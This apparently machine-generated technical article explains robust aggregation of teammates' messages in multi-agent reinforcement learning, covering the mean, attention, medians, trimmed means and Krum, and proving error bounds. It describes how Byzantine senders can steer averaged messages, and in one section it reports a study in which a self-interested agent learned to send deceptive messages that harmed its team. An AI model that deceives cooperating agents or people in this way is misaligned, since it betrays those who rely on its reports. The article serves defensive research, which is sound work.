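# Robust aggregation of teammate messages with medians, trimmed means and attention discounting

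## How agents combine teammates' messages and what one false message can do

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several software agents learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. Agents in a cooperative team all work for the same reward and often learn to send one another messages, each a vector of numbers. An agent usually combines the messages it receives into one vector before it acts, and a single false message can distort the result. Robust aggregation uses a rule that keeps the combined vector close to the true messages even when some messages are false. The best-known rules are the median and the trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme values before averaging. Most versions proposed for teams of agents come from federated learning, which trains one model across many separate devices.

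### From observation to action

Agents send messages because none of them sees the whole environment, a condition called partial observability. *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus, 2016) describes a traffic task in which up to ten cars cross a junction on a 14-by-14 grid. At each time step, a car either moves forward one cell or brakes. It sees other cars only within the 3-by-3 block of cells around it, but can send messages to all of them. A run fails if any two cars collide. With the simplest network tested, cars failed in 20.6% of runs without communication and 2.2% with it. Even cars that could not see each other completed about 90% of runs when they could exchange messages, so a trained agent may rely heavily on what its teammates send.

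Most systems of this kind turn messages into actions in much the same stages, which Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe in *Network Topology and Information Efficiency of Multi-Agent Systems*. The sender uses a learned network, the encoder, to turn its observation into a vector called the message embedding, which it sends. The receiver collects n such vectors from its teammates, and its aggregator, a function of all n, combines them into one vector. That vector and the receiver's own observation update the recurrent state, a memory vector that the receiver carries from one time step to the next. The policy, the part of the network that chooses actions, takes the recurrent state as its input.

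The entries of a message embedding have no predefined meaning. Training adjusts the encoder, the aggregator and the policy together to increase the team's reward, usually with information about the whole environment that no single agent will have later. After training, each agent acts on its own observations and incoming messages, and no central controller can compare a message with the true state of the environment. This describes agents that exchange numbers. *Securing Multi-Agent Systems by Design* (2026) points out that aggregation rules built for numerical vectors do not apply directly to the written answers that teams of language models exchange.

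### Averaging and attention

The simplest aggregator is the mean. Sukhbaatar and his co-authors used it in CommNet, the model behind the traffic results, and Wittner (2026), in *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of 29 papers, treats fully connected designs like it as the base for later, more selective ones. If $m_1, \dots, m_n$ are the messages that reach a receiver, the aggregate is

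$$c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} m_i .$$

In CommNet, the message is the sender's internal state vector. Dividing by n lets the same network work for a team of any size, even as cars enter and leave the junction. The order of the messages makes no difference.

An average gives a teammate on the far side of the map as much say as one about to collide with the receiver. Attention replaces the equal shares with learned ones. In TarMAC, which Das, Gervet and colleagues (2018), in *TarMAC*, introduced, each message has two parts: a key $k_i$, which describes whom the message is for, and a value $v_i$, which carries the content. The receiver computes a query $q$ from its recurrent state, a vector that describes what it currently needs. The better a key matches the query, the larger the share its value gets:

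$$c = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i v_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{\exp\left(q \cdot k_i/\sqrt{d}\right)}{\sum_{l=1}^{n}\exp\left(q \cdot k_l/\sqrt{d}\right)} ,$$

where $d$ is the length of the key. The number $\alpha_i$ is the attention weight of message $i$. The exponentials make every weight positive, and the denominator makes the weights add up to 1. If all keys match the query equally well, attention reduces to the plain average.

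In one task from Das and colleagues, four agents search a picture of colored shapes, each for a particular color. When agent 2 passes a blue patch, agent 4, whose goal is blue, starts giving agent 2's messages a high weight and later reaches the patch. Das and colleagues think that each message's key probably encodes the color and its value the location. Training did not specify what either should encode.

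Averaging and attention are both still in use. *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (2026) builds its architecture on attention over messages, but attention isn't always worth the extra computation. In the StarCraft battle scenarios of *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Under Constrained Communications* (2026), attention beat averaging throughout the hardest scenario, but averaging did about as well in two others once messages could pass through enough intermediate agents.

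### Two false reports among nine

Suppose nine teammates each report one number, say an estimate of the same distance. Seven are honest and report 4.7, 4.8, 4.9, 5.0, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.3, which average 5.0. Two are malicious and both report 100. A receiver that averages all nine gets

$$\frac{35 + 200}{9} \approx 26.1 ,$$

which is more than twenty units from anything an honest teammate reported. (The median of the same nine numbers is 5.1.) Limiting the range of possible messages helps only partly. If the channel can carry nothing above 10, two reports of 10 still bring the mean to about 6.1, outside the honest reports altogether.

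The effect of a wrong average depends on the agent's policy. Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2021), in *Mis-spoke or mis-lead*, examine agents that score every available action and take the one with the highest score. A false message changes the aggregate, which changes the scores, and the agent errs if a worse action now scores highest. If the same action still scores highest, the agent's behavior at that step doesn't change. Even a changed action may do little harm, because a well-trained agent often has several good options. Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026), in *Finding the Weakest Link*, therefore separate an attack's success, meaning that the victim acts differently, from its impact, meaning that the team does worse. The mathematics of robust aggregation bounds only the error in the aggregate, not the reward that the team loses.

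The loss can still be large. In *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022) give the example of an agent that steers by the average of the GPS coordinates its teammates send. An attacker can shift that average by sending extreme coordinates. They also trained attackers against agents in a food-collecting game and an inventory task. Under the strongest attacks, agents without a working defense sometimes did worse than agents that did not communicate.

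### Misleading messages that no one designed

The attackers in these examples intend harm, but Blumenkamp and Prorok (2020), in *The Emergence of Adversarial Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found that a self-interested agent can learn to send misleading messages without being rewarded for deception. They first trained cooperative teams on three grid-world tasks, with an aggregator that summed messages from agents within range. Then they replaced one agent with another that learned to maximize only its own reward, while the other agents' policies stayed fixed.

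In the first task, six agents earn reward for entering cells that no agent has visited yet, so each cell one agent claims is lost to the others. The cooperative team had an average return of 67.1 per agent. With the self-interested agent sending messages, the others' average fell to 45.6, while its own return was 103.7. When Blumenkamp and Prorok cut off its messages, the others recovered to 58.6 and its return dropped to 45.5. Most of the harm therefore came from its messages rather than its greedy movement. They also trained a decoder to reconstruct an honest agent's observation from its message. Given the self-interested agent's messages, the decoder produced a false map of where that agent had been.

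Across the three tasks, communication raised the self-interested agent's return by 112% to 229%. The 112% figure, from a path-planning task, is uncertain because the return without messages was 17.8 with a standard deviation of 19.8. The effect disappeared in an environment where the agents did not compete for anything. A team deployed with a fixed policy can't adapt to a self-interested agent, but when the rest of the team resumed training alongside it in the first task, their return recovered to 60.8 and its return fell to 32.9.

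### The threat model

A threat model states what an attacker can do and what it knows. Here, up to f of the n messages that reach a receiver at one time step come from malicious senders, and the receiver does not know which. A malicious sender may transmit anything. Such behavior is called "Byzantine", a term from distributed computing that covers broken machines as well as hostile ones. The running example has n = 9 and f = 2. Sun and colleagues assume that f is less than half of the messages, because an attacker needs resources to take over each channel and would find it hard to take over most of them unnoticed. Some such limit is necessary because, if half the senders are malicious, they can coordinate false messages that are as consistent as the true ones, and no rule based only on the message values can distinguish the two groups.

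An adversary can intercept messages in flight and replace them with false ones, or it can hijack a teammate, which then broadcasts forged messages under its legitimate identity. *Retrofitting Multi-Agent Systems for Harsh Communication Environments via Latent Dynamics Prediction* (2026) lists both attacks for teams that communicate by radio. Encryption protects only against interception. The aggregator receives n vectors in either case, so it cannot distinguish between the two attacks.

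In the setting of Sun and colleagues, agents learn in a safe environment such as a simulator and meet the attacker only after deployment. The attack therefore leaves the encoder, the aggregator and the policy intact. But the policy was trained without false messages, so it had no incentive to learn to guard against them. For this reason, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends testing any communication module with messages removed, delayed or corrupted.

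An attacker's strength depends heavily on what it knows. The weaker kind, called a black-box attacker, receives what the compromised teammate receives and chooses what that teammate sends, but doesn't know how the receivers work inside. It can still do harm because it can learn from results. Xue and colleagues trained one by reinforcement learning, with the team's loss as its reward and a penalty for straying far from the message the teammate would normally have sent. The compromised agents otherwise moved as usual, so only their messages could give them away.

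A white-box attacker knows the aggregator, the receiver's policy and all their parameters, so it can compute in advance which change to a message will most affect the receiver's choice of action. Xue and colleagues set this case aside as "too idealistic", while Standen and colleagues adopt it because they want to know the worst case. The white-box assumption is more useful for judging a defense because a guarantee that holds against an attacker who knows everything also holds against one who knows less, but not the reverse. The self-interested agent of Blumenkamp and Prorok falls between a white-box attacker and one with less knowledge. It acted on local observations like any teammate, but its training rule used the gradients of the other agents' action probabilities with respect to its own parameters, which only a white-box attacker would have.

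### What federated learning is and why averaging failed there

*Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016) introduced federated learning, a method developed at Google to train a model on data that never leaves people's phones. In each round, a server sends the current model to a group of devices. Each device trains the model a little on its own data and returns the change, and the server averages the changes, giving more weight to devices that hold more examples. Google used the method to improve next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard (Gafni, Shlezinger and colleagues, *Federated Learning*, 2021).

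The server never sees the data, so it has no direct way to check whether an update is genuine. McMahan and colleagues named devices that send corrupted updates as a practical problem and left it outside their scope. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, took up the same problem for training that is spread over many machines, and proved that averaging cannot survive even one Byzantine participant. Let the aggregate be any weighted sum $\sum_i \lambda_i V_i$ of the vectors $V_i$ with fixed, non-zero weights $\lambda_i$, and let $U$ be whatever result the attacker wants. The last participant sends

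$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1}\lambda_i V_i\Big),$$

and the aggregate is exactly $U$. In the running example, suppose one of the two malicious teammates reports an innocent 5.0. The other can still set the mean to 20 by reporting 140, or to 0 by reporting −40. To hit a target exactly it must know the other reports, but it needs no such knowledge to push the mean far away.

Attention has the same weakness. The weights in TarMAC depend on the keys and the query but not on the values, and they are never exactly zero. Once the keys are fixed, the aggregate is again a weighted sum of the values, so a malicious sender can offset a small weight by sending a more extreme value. The sender also writes its own key, so it can try to raise its weight.

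A server that collects updates is much like a receiver that collects messages, so the rules developed for servers seemed usable for messages too. The comparison is loose, because a server folds each aggregate into a model over many rounds of training, whereas a receiver acts on it at once. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) describes the shared task as combining honest and Byzantine inputs without knowing which is which. The established rules it names include the coordinate-wise median and trimmed mean, the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the inputs) and Krum, which selects the one input that lies closest to its nearest neighbors. None of these rules is a fixed weighted sum, because how much a message counts depends on where it lies among the others. If the median of the reports is below 10, for example, changing one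 report from 10 to 100 does not move it.

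## Medians and trimmed means, and the error they guarantee

Finding a median requires putting the reports in order, but vectors have no natural order. A designer who wants a receiver to take the median of several message embeddings therefore has to choose how to define the middle of a set of vectors, and more than one definition is reasonable.

### Four definitions of the middle

The coordinate-wise median handles each entry of the message separately. Its k-th entry is the ordinary median of the k-th entries of all n messages, or the midpoint of the two middle values when n is even. The trimmed mean also works entry by entry. If $m^{(1)}_k \le \dots \le m^{(n)}_k$ are the k-th entries in increasing order, it drops the b smallest and the b largest and averages the others:

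$$\mathrm{trim}_b(m_1,\dots,m_n)_k = \frac{1}{n-2b}\sum_{j=b+1}^{n-b} m^{(j)}_k .$$

The trimmed mean is the plain mean when b = 0. When n is odd and b = (n − 1)/2, only the middle value remains, so the trimmed mean is the median.

The geometric median and the medoid use the total distance to all the messages instead. In symbols, the geometric median is

$$\mathrm{GM}(m_1,\dots,m_n) = \arg\min_{y \in \mathbb{R}^d} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert y - m_i \rVert ,$$

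where d is the number of entries in a message. The medoid minimizes the same sum, but only over the messages themselves, so its output is always something that a teammate actually sent. As *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2017) notes, the geometric median need not be one of the inputs, and it is unique unless all the inputs lie on one line.

A small case separates these rules. Suppose three teammates report an object's position as (0, 0), (4, 1) and (1, 4). The mean is about (1.67, 1.67) and the geometric median is close by, at about (1.63, 1.63). The medoid is (0, 0), because that report has the smallest total distance to the other two. The coordinate-wise median is (1, 1), which takes its first entry from one teammate and its second from another and matches nobody's report. (Dropping one value at each end gives (1, 1) as well.)

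For single numbers, the median always lies within the range of the honest reports as long as fewer than half of all reports are malicious. But in two or more dimensions, the geometric median can fall outside the convex hull of the honest inputs (the smallest convex region that contains them all), as *Practical Validity Conditions for Byzantine-Tolerant Federated Learning* (2026) proves.

In the running example, the median is 5.1, the fifth of the nine reports in order. A trimmed mean with b = 2 drops 4.7, 4.8 and both false reports of 100, and the remaining five, from 4.9 to 5.3, also average 5.1. The geometric median and the medoid give 5.1 as well, since for an odd number of reports on a line both equal the median. The honest reports average 5.0, so each rule has an error of 0.1. No other pair of false reports could cause a larger error in the median or the trimmed mean. Two extra values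 shift each honest report by at most two places in the order, which keeps both results between 4.9 and 5.1.

### Krum

The medoid depends on plain distances. Blanchard and colleagues showed that a version with squared distances tolerates one malicious participant but not two. The mean is the point with the smallest total squared distance to the inputs, so the squared version always selects the input closest to the mean. One malicious sender can move the mean, and a second can report exactly the new mean. In the running example, if the two malicious teammates report 765 and 100, the mean of all nine reports is 100, and the squared version returns 100.

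A safer approach is to look at every group of n − f inputs and keep the one whose members lie closest together. Blanchard and colleagues rejected it because the number of groups grows exponentially. That growth is a serious problem for a server with hundreds of workers, but it matters much less for a receiver with nine teammates, who form only 36 groups of seven.

Their own rule, Krum, scores each input by its distance to its nearest neighbors alone:

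$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert m_i - m_j \rVert^2 ,$$

where $N_i$ contains the n − f − 2 inputs closest to $m_i$. The output is the input with the lowest score. In the running example each report has five such neighbors. A report of 100 has one neighbor at distance 0, its accomplice, and four about 95 away, for a score of about 36,000. The reports 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1 tie at 0.19, and Krum breaks the tie by the sender's number.

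Krum may still select a malicious input, and most of the proof by Blanchard and colleagues deals with that case. To be selected, a malicious input must have a score at least as low as every honest one. Each honest input has f + 1 non-neighbors, and at most f of them can be malicious, so at least one is honest and lies at least as far away as every neighbor. Distances between honest inputs therefore limit every honest score, which in turn limits how far the selected input can be from the honest ones.

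The theorem applies to training in which each worker sends an estimate of the gradient, the vector that shows how the model's error changes with each parameter. It assumes that honest estimates are independent draws around the true gradient, that 2f + 2 < n, and that the gradient is long compared with the noise. With nine workers, two of them malicious, the gradient must be about six times as long as the standard deviation of one honest estimate. This condition eventually fails because gradients shrink as training approaches a minimum, so Blanchard and colleagues could guarantee only that training reaches a region where the error is almost flat.

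Krum requires 2f + 2 < n, which allows up to three malicious senders among nine. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) modifies Krum to discard each input's f farthest neighbors rather than f + 1. This allows any f below n/2, or up to four malicious senders among nine. On the running example, the modified version has no tie and returns 5.0.

### The breakdown point

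The breakdown point of an aggregator is the smallest fraction of corrupted inputs that can move its output arbitrarily far. One corrupted report is enough to break the mean, while the median of nine reports breaks down only when five are corrupted. If four malicious teammates all report 100 and the honest reports are lower, the median is the largest honest report. As the number of reports grows, the median's breakdown point approaches one half.

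A trimmed mean breaks down at b + 1 corrupted inputs, so its tolerance depends on the choice of b. If the teammate who reported 4.7 is also malicious and reports 100 instead, a trimmed mean with b = 2 keeps one of the three false reports and rises to 24.1, while the median moves only to 5.2.

*Distributed Robust Learning* (2014) gives the geometric median's breakdown point as one half. Moving a candidate point a long distance D away from the honest messages adds almost D to its distance from each of them and reduces its distance from each malicious message by at most D. If most messages are honest, the move increases the total distance, which the geometric median minimizes. The same argument applies to the medoid with plain distances. The adapted Krum also tolerates any number of malicious messages below half, if f is set high enough.

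A high breakdown point guarantees a finite error, but that error may still be far too large for the output to be useful. If the seven honest reports are spread a hundred times more widely around the same average, from −25 to 35, and the two false reports stay at 100, the median becomes 15, an error of 10, although its breakdown point has not changed. A perfect breakdown point is also trivial to achieve. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) point out in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* that a server that always outputs zero is immune to malicious workers but learns nothing. A useful guarantee has to bound how far the output can be from the honest average.

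### A bound on the size of the error

Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*, proposed the definition that much of the later work uses. Let H be a set of n − f messages, and let $\bar m_H$ be their average. An aggregator F is (f, κ)-robust if, for all possible messages and every such set H,

$$\lVert F(m_1,\dots,m_n) - \bar m_H \rVert^2 \;\le\; \kappa \cdot \frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i \in H} \lVert m_i - \bar m_H \rVert^2 .$$

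The left side is the squared error, and the sum on the right, divided by n − f, is the variance of the messages in H. The inequality must hold for every set H of n − f messages because the receiver does not know which messages are honest. Malicious messages affect only the left side, and however extreme they are, the squared error cannot exceed κ times the honest variance. The robustness coefficient κ is fixed in advance by n, f and the choice of rule, so the guarantee is tight when honest teammates agree closely.

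The mean has no finite κ. Allouah and colleagues proved the values below for the other rules, with Krum in its adapted form and the trimmed mean set to b = f. The last three columns show these values for nine messages.

| Aggregator | κ | f = 1 | f = 2 | f = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | $\frac{6f}{n-2f}\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$ | 0.98 | 3.36 | 120 |
| Coordinate-wise median | $4\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)^2$ | 5.22 | 7.84 | 100 |
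| Geometric median | $4\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)^2$ | 5.22 | 7.84 | 100 |
| Krum | $6\left(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\right)$ | 6.86 | 8.40 | 30 |

The running example satisfies the bound easily. The honest variance is 0.04, and the squared error of both the median and the trimmed mean is 0.01, a ratio of 0.25. The bound allows the trimmed mean a squared error of 3.36 × 0.04 ≈ 0.13, which is an error of about 0.37, and it allows the median an error of about 0.56. Both limits are several times 0.1, the largest error the attackers could cause here, because κ has to cover every possible arrangement of the honest messages and this one is evenly spread. The mean's squared error was about 446, more than 11,000 times the honest variance.

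The number of honest messages minus the number of malicious ones, n − 2f, appears in every denominator, so all the guarantees weaken quickly as f approaches half of n. When f is a small share of n, the trimmed mean has a clear advantage because its κ shrinks toward zero along with f. With f = 0, it drops nothing and equals the honest average. The median can differ from that average even when everyone is honest. For example, if five teammates report 0 and four report 1, the median is 0 and the average is 0.44.

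The table's entries are upper limits, and the true worst case may be lower, so the table should not be used to rank the rules. For example, when f = 4, a trimmed mean that drops four values from each end of nine is the median, yet the two rows give 120 and 100. Bareilles and colleagues defined the smallest κ that works for a given rule and found that bounds previously considered tight are loose. They lowered the factor of 6 for Krum to about 5.83. With nine messages and f = 2, their results place Krum's true coefficient between 1.33 and 8.16.

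They also gave the first proof that MultiKrum is robust. MultiKrum averages the m inputs with the lowest scores instead of selecting one, and practitioners already preferred it to Krum because it did better in experiments. For nine messages, f = 2 and m = 7, their bound is about 4.98. On the running example, MultiKrum with these settings averages exactly the seven honest reports.

Other papers measure the error against quantities other than the variance, so their coefficients are not comparable with those in the table. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under $(L_0, L_1)$-Smoothness* (2026) leaves out the squares and bounds the geometric median's error by 2(1 + f/(n − 2f)) times the average distance of the honest messages from their mean. In the running example this gives 0.48, a little better than 0.56. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Online Learning* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses the largest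 honest deviation, which is 0.3 in the example and would grow if even one honest teammate sent an unusual report.

### Why the trimmed mean's bound holds

The proof by Allouah and colleagues is short when each message is a single number. Put the n reports in order, let K be the n − 2f reports that the trimmed mean keeps, and let H be the honest ones. The error is the average of $m_i - \bar m_H$ over K. The same differences summed over H come to zero, by the definition of an average, so subtracting them changes nothing. Reports in both K and H then cancel, which leaves

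$$\mathrm{trim}_f - \bar m_H = \frac{1}{n-2f}\Big(\sum_{i \in K \setminus H}(m_i - \bar m_H) \;-\; \sum_{i \in H \setminus K}(m_i - \bar m_H)\Big).$$

The first sum covers malicious reports that the rule kept, and the second covers honest reports that it dropped. There are at most f of the former and 2f of the latter. The square of a sum of 3f terms is at most 3f times the sum of their squares, so

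$$(\mathrm{trim}_f - \bar m_H)^2 \le \frac{3f}{(n-2f)^2}\Big(\sum_{i \in K \setminus H}(m_i - \bar m_H)^2 + \sum_{i \in H \setminus K}(m_i - \bar m_H)^2\Big).$$

The malicious reports still have to be removed from the right side. Suppose the rule kept q of them. At most f − q malicious reports are then left to be among the f largest, so at least q of the f largest reports are honest, and likewise at least q of the f smallest. Each malicious report that the rule kept can therefore be matched with its own pair of dropped honest reports, one at or below it and one at or above it. A number between two others is never farther from $\bar m_H$ than both of them. The first sum of squares is thus no larger than the second, and the second is at most the sum over all honest reports. The squared error is at most

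$$\frac{6f}{(n-2f)^2}\sum_{i \in H}(m_i - \bar m_H)^2 ,$$

which is the κ in the table times the honest variance.

The result extends to vectors because the trimmed mean treats each entry separately. Squared errors and variances both add up across entries, so the same κ holds for messages of any length, although the variance of the honest messages usually grows with the number of entries. The same argument gives the coefficient for the coordinate-wise median. For single numbers, this median equals the geometric median, so the geometric median's bound applies to each entry.

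In the running example, the rule kept no malicious report, and the whole error of (0.3 + 0.2)/5 = 0.1 comes from dropping the honest 4.7 and 4.8. When malicious senders all report high values, the rule discards honest low ones, so the result shifts upward even though the malicious reports have no direct effect on it. This may explain a result in *Phocas* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2018), where 6 of 20 workers sent the negative sum of all the correct gradients, multiplied by 10²⁰. Training with Krum still made slow progress, but training with the trimmed mean settled on a bad solution.

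### How the two coordinate-wise rules entered machine learning

Statisticians had used medians and trimmed means against outliers long before federated learning. Yin and colleagues analyzed the coordinate-wise versions for distributed training and asked how accurate a protected method can be. In their setting, N machines hold k data points each, and a fraction α of the machines is malicious. They proved that no method can guarantee an error smaller than the order of

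$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{k}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{kN}} .$$

The first term is the error that malicious machines can always cause, and the second is the ordinary sampling error from finite data. For loss functions that curve upward everywhere, the trimmed mean achieves this rate up to constant and logarithmic factors. The median's rate has an extra term of order 1/k, because the median of a skewed distribution differs from its mean. However, the median's guarantee needs weaker assumptions. It requires only limited variance and skewness in the honest gradients, while the trimmed mean's requires extreme values to be exponentially rare.

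They also tested both rules on recognizing handwritten digits with 40 machines. Two machines trained on false labels, with each digit y replaced by 9 − y, so the gradients they sent were wrong but not extreme. A simple classifier reached 88.0% accuracy when all the machines trained on correct labels. With the two machines using false labels, it reached 76.8% with the mean, 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean.

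These rates don't apply well to messages between agents. They describe what happens as each machine collects more data, but a receiver gets only one message from each teammate per time step. The (f, κ) bound suits that situation better because it applies to a single round and makes no assumption about how the honest messages are generated.

### What the receiver must know in advance

The trimmed mean and Krum both need a value for f before they can run. The coordinate-wise and geometric medians do not, which *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) counts as an advantage. But the medians' guarantee still depends on f, because without a limit on the number of malicious senders, nobody can determine κ or whether a finite κ exists.

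Setting b too low is dangerous, as the jump to 24.1 showed, but setting it too high does less harm. Xie and colleagues bounded the trimmed mean's expected squared error when honest inputs are independent draws from one distribution and b may exceed the number of malicious inputs. For nine inputs with two malicious, the bound is 1.68 times the variance of an honest input at b = 2, 3.5 times at b = 3 and 7.8 times at b = 4. In the running example, the output is 5.1 for all three settings. So if the designer is unsure how many inputs are malicious, it is safer to trim too much than too little.

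The number has to come from outside the rule. Dong and colleagues assume that the server can only roughly estimate an upper bound. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) likewise assumes an estimated fraction no smaller than the true one. For a team of agents, someone would have to judge how many teammates an attacker could plausibly take over.

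When an agent moves, n changes as teammates come in and out of range. Suppose the receiver in the running example hears only five of its nine teammates, including both malicious ones. The margin n − 2f drops from 5 to 1, and κ rises to 36 for both the median and the trimmed mean. If it hears only four, half of the messages are malicious and no rule can give a guarantee. A designer therefore has to limit f relative to the fewest messages a receiver might get, rather than the size of the team.

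Even if the receiver knows n and f, it cannot compute the largest possible error at a given moment. That calculation requires the variance of the honest messages, which the receiver cannot compute without knowing which messages are honest. In the example, only someone who already knows that the two reports of 100 are false can compute the trimmed mean's limit of 0.37.

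## When honest teammates have different things to say

Every guarantee so far is a multiple of the spread among honest messages. If seven teammates measure the same distance, that spread is measurement error, and better sensors would reduce it. But if they are looking at seven different rooms, the spread comes from real differences in what they see, and they communicate to share those differences.

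### The similarity premise

The argument for taking a median of messages assumes that all honest senders estimate the same quantity, that their reports differ only by noise that raises a report about as often as it lowers one, and that the receiver needs an estimate of that quantity. The receiver can then use the center of the reports. The distance reports in the running example satisfy all three assumptions, which is why the median did so well on them.

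Teammates who see different parts of the world often violate the first premise. In the traffic task from Sukhbaatar et al., two cars at opposite ends of the junction describe different cells, so their messages would differ even with perfect sensors.

The second premise then fails too. Noise cancels out as more teammates report, but a tenth teammate who looks somewhere new adds information the other nine lacked. The differences also need not be symmetric. If most teammates see nothing important most of the time, honest reports cluster at one value with a few far off to one side, so the median and the mean differ.

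The third premise often fails because the receiver doesn't need the center of the messages. A car about to enter a junction needs to know about the nearest oncoming car, even if most of its teammates are watching something else. Attention lets a receiver give more weight to the messages it needs, as it did for agent 4 in the TarMAC search task.

The first two premises together amount to a similarity premise, that honest messages are nearly copies of one another.

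### A hazard that only one teammate sees

Suppose one entry of each message represents danger at the next junction, where 0 means no danger and 1 means a blocked road. All nine teammates are honest, but only one, a scout, can see the junction. The scout sends 1 and the others send 0.

The median, the trimmed mean with b = 2, the geometric median and Krum all give 0. The plain mean is 1/9, or about 0.11. That is a faint signal, but a policy trained with the mean can learn to brake whenever this entry rises above 0. With the median, the aggregate is the same as on a clear road, so no amount of training can recover the warning from it. The median changes only when at least five of the nine teammates see the hazard. The trimmed mean changes when three see it, rising to 0.2.

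The guarantees all hold in this case. If the honest set H is the scout and any six of the others, their average is 1/7 and their variance is 6/49. An output of 0 then has a squared error of 1/49, which is only 0.17 times the variance, while the trimmed mean's bound allows 3.36 times. The bound limits the distance from the honest average, and one report out of seven barely moves that average. Losing the scout's report therefore adds little error by this measure, even if the receiver drives into the blocked road as a result.

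### A team split between plus one and minus one

*Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) describes a failure that can occur without any rare event. An odd number of honest participants each hold +1 or −1, split almost evenly. Their mean is close to 0, but the median, the geometric median and Krum all return +1 or −1.

With five reports of +1 and four of −1, the mean is 0.11 and the median is 1, the same median as if all nine had reported +1. If one teammate switches from +1 to −1, the mean moves only to −0.11, while the median drops to −1.

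A single malicious teammate can exploit disagreement among honest ones. Suppose eight honest teammates are evenly split between +1 and −1, and one malicious teammate sends +1. The honest reports have mean 0 and variance 1. The median of all nine reports is 1, so its error equals the standard deviation of the honest reports. A trimmed mean with b = 1 gives only 0.14. Allouah and colleagues used this pattern to prove that κ for the median, the geometric median and Krum is never below 1/3, however small the malicious share. With one malicious sender among a thousand, it is still at least 0.998. The trimmed mean's κ, by contrast, shrinks toward zero with f.

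Karimireddy and colleagues also measured the damage in training with 20 workers, none of them malicious. The task was to recognize handwritten digits, with each successive digit rarer in the data than the one before. When the workers held random samples, every rule reached at least 97.7% accuracy. When different workers held different digits, the mean still reached 98.8%, but Krum fell to 89.9%, the geometric median to 82.6% and the coordinate-wise median to 80.4%. The three lower scores correspond to a model that has learned only the two or three most common digits.

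### The floor under every rule

Allouah and colleagues proved that κ cannot be smaller than f/(n − 2f) for any rule, which limits how well a rule can keep the scout's report and still discard lies. Their proof uses only one set of inputs, with n − f zeros and f ones.

Suppose first that the ones are lies. The honest messages are then all 0, so their average and variance are both 0. The squared error may be at most κ times the variance, which is 0 for any finite κ, so the rule must return exactly 0.

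Now suppose that the ones are honest and that f of the zeros are lies. The honest messages are f ones and n − 2f zeros, with

$$\bar m_H = \frac{f}{n-f}, \qquad \frac{1}{n-f}\sum_{i\in H}(m_i-\bar m_H)^2 = \frac{f(n-2f)}{(n-f)^2}.$$

The inputs have not changed, so the output is still 0, and its squared error is $f^2/(n-f)^2$. The guarantee requires

$$\frac{f^2}{(n-f)^2} \le \kappa\,\frac{f(n-2f)}{(n-f)^2}, \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \kappa \ge \frac{f}{n-2f}.$$

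If two of nine messages are malicious, the honest average in the second case is 2/7, or about 0.29, and κ must be at least 2/5, or 0.4. This minimum is about 0.14 with one malicious message and 4 with four. If half or more of the messages are malicious, every honest message in the second case can be 1. The rule would then have to return both 0 and 1, so no finite κ exists.

The argument works for every rule that depends only on the messages, because the messages are identical in the two cases. Randomizing the rule does not help, since an expected squared error of 0 in the first case forces the output to be 0 every time. The first half of the proof also covers the scout's case. If at most f teammates see the hazard and all the others send 0, every rule with a finite κ returns 0. With f = 2, for example, a receiver that can ignore any two liars must also ignore two honest teammates who are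 the only ones to report a hazard.

The floor is a multiple of the honest variance, so it matters more when honest teammates differ more. The seven honest distance reports had a variance of 0.04. Any rule risks an error of about 0.13 on some set of honest reports with that variance. If the variance were a hundred times larger, the unavoidable error would be about 12.6.

Karimireddy and colleagues proved a similar limit for training. A worker whose update looks unlike all the others may be an attacker or may hold rare and valuable data, and the server cannot tell which. Training for longer does not reduce the resulting error. They also found that this limit can be avoided if the model is large enough to fit every honest worker's data at once. All the honest gradients then shrink to zero as training approaches the solution, so a malicious one stands out. This does not work for messages between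 acting agents, because the scout's report stays different for as long as the scout sees something different.

To do better, a receiver needs information from outside this set of messages, such as its own observations, the sender's past record, or a second copy of the same message sent by another route.

### Agents that exchange what they have learned

The assumption that honest teammates send similar messages is much safer when agents exchange parameters during training than when they exchange observations while acting. If several agents learn the same task, their parameters are all estimates of the same best solution, and differences between them mostly reflect how far each agent has progressed in training.

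Bhowmick, Shabbir and colleagues, in *Resilient Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Using Medoid and Soft-medoid Based Aggregation*, studied eight agents that learned the same simulated control task in separate copies of the environment. Each agent shared the parameters of its policy and of its critic, the function that estimates how much reward an action will bring. It then replaced its own parameters with an aggregate of its neighbors' and its own. One aggregator was the medoid. Another was a smoother version, the soft-medoid, a weighted average in which input i has the weight

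$$s_i = \frac{\exp\big(-\tfrac{1}{T}\sum_j \lVert m_j-m_i\rVert\big)}{\sum_q \exp\big(-\tfrac{1}{T}\sum_j \lVert m_j-m_q\rVert\big)}.$$

A very small T gives the medoid and a very large T gives the plain mean.

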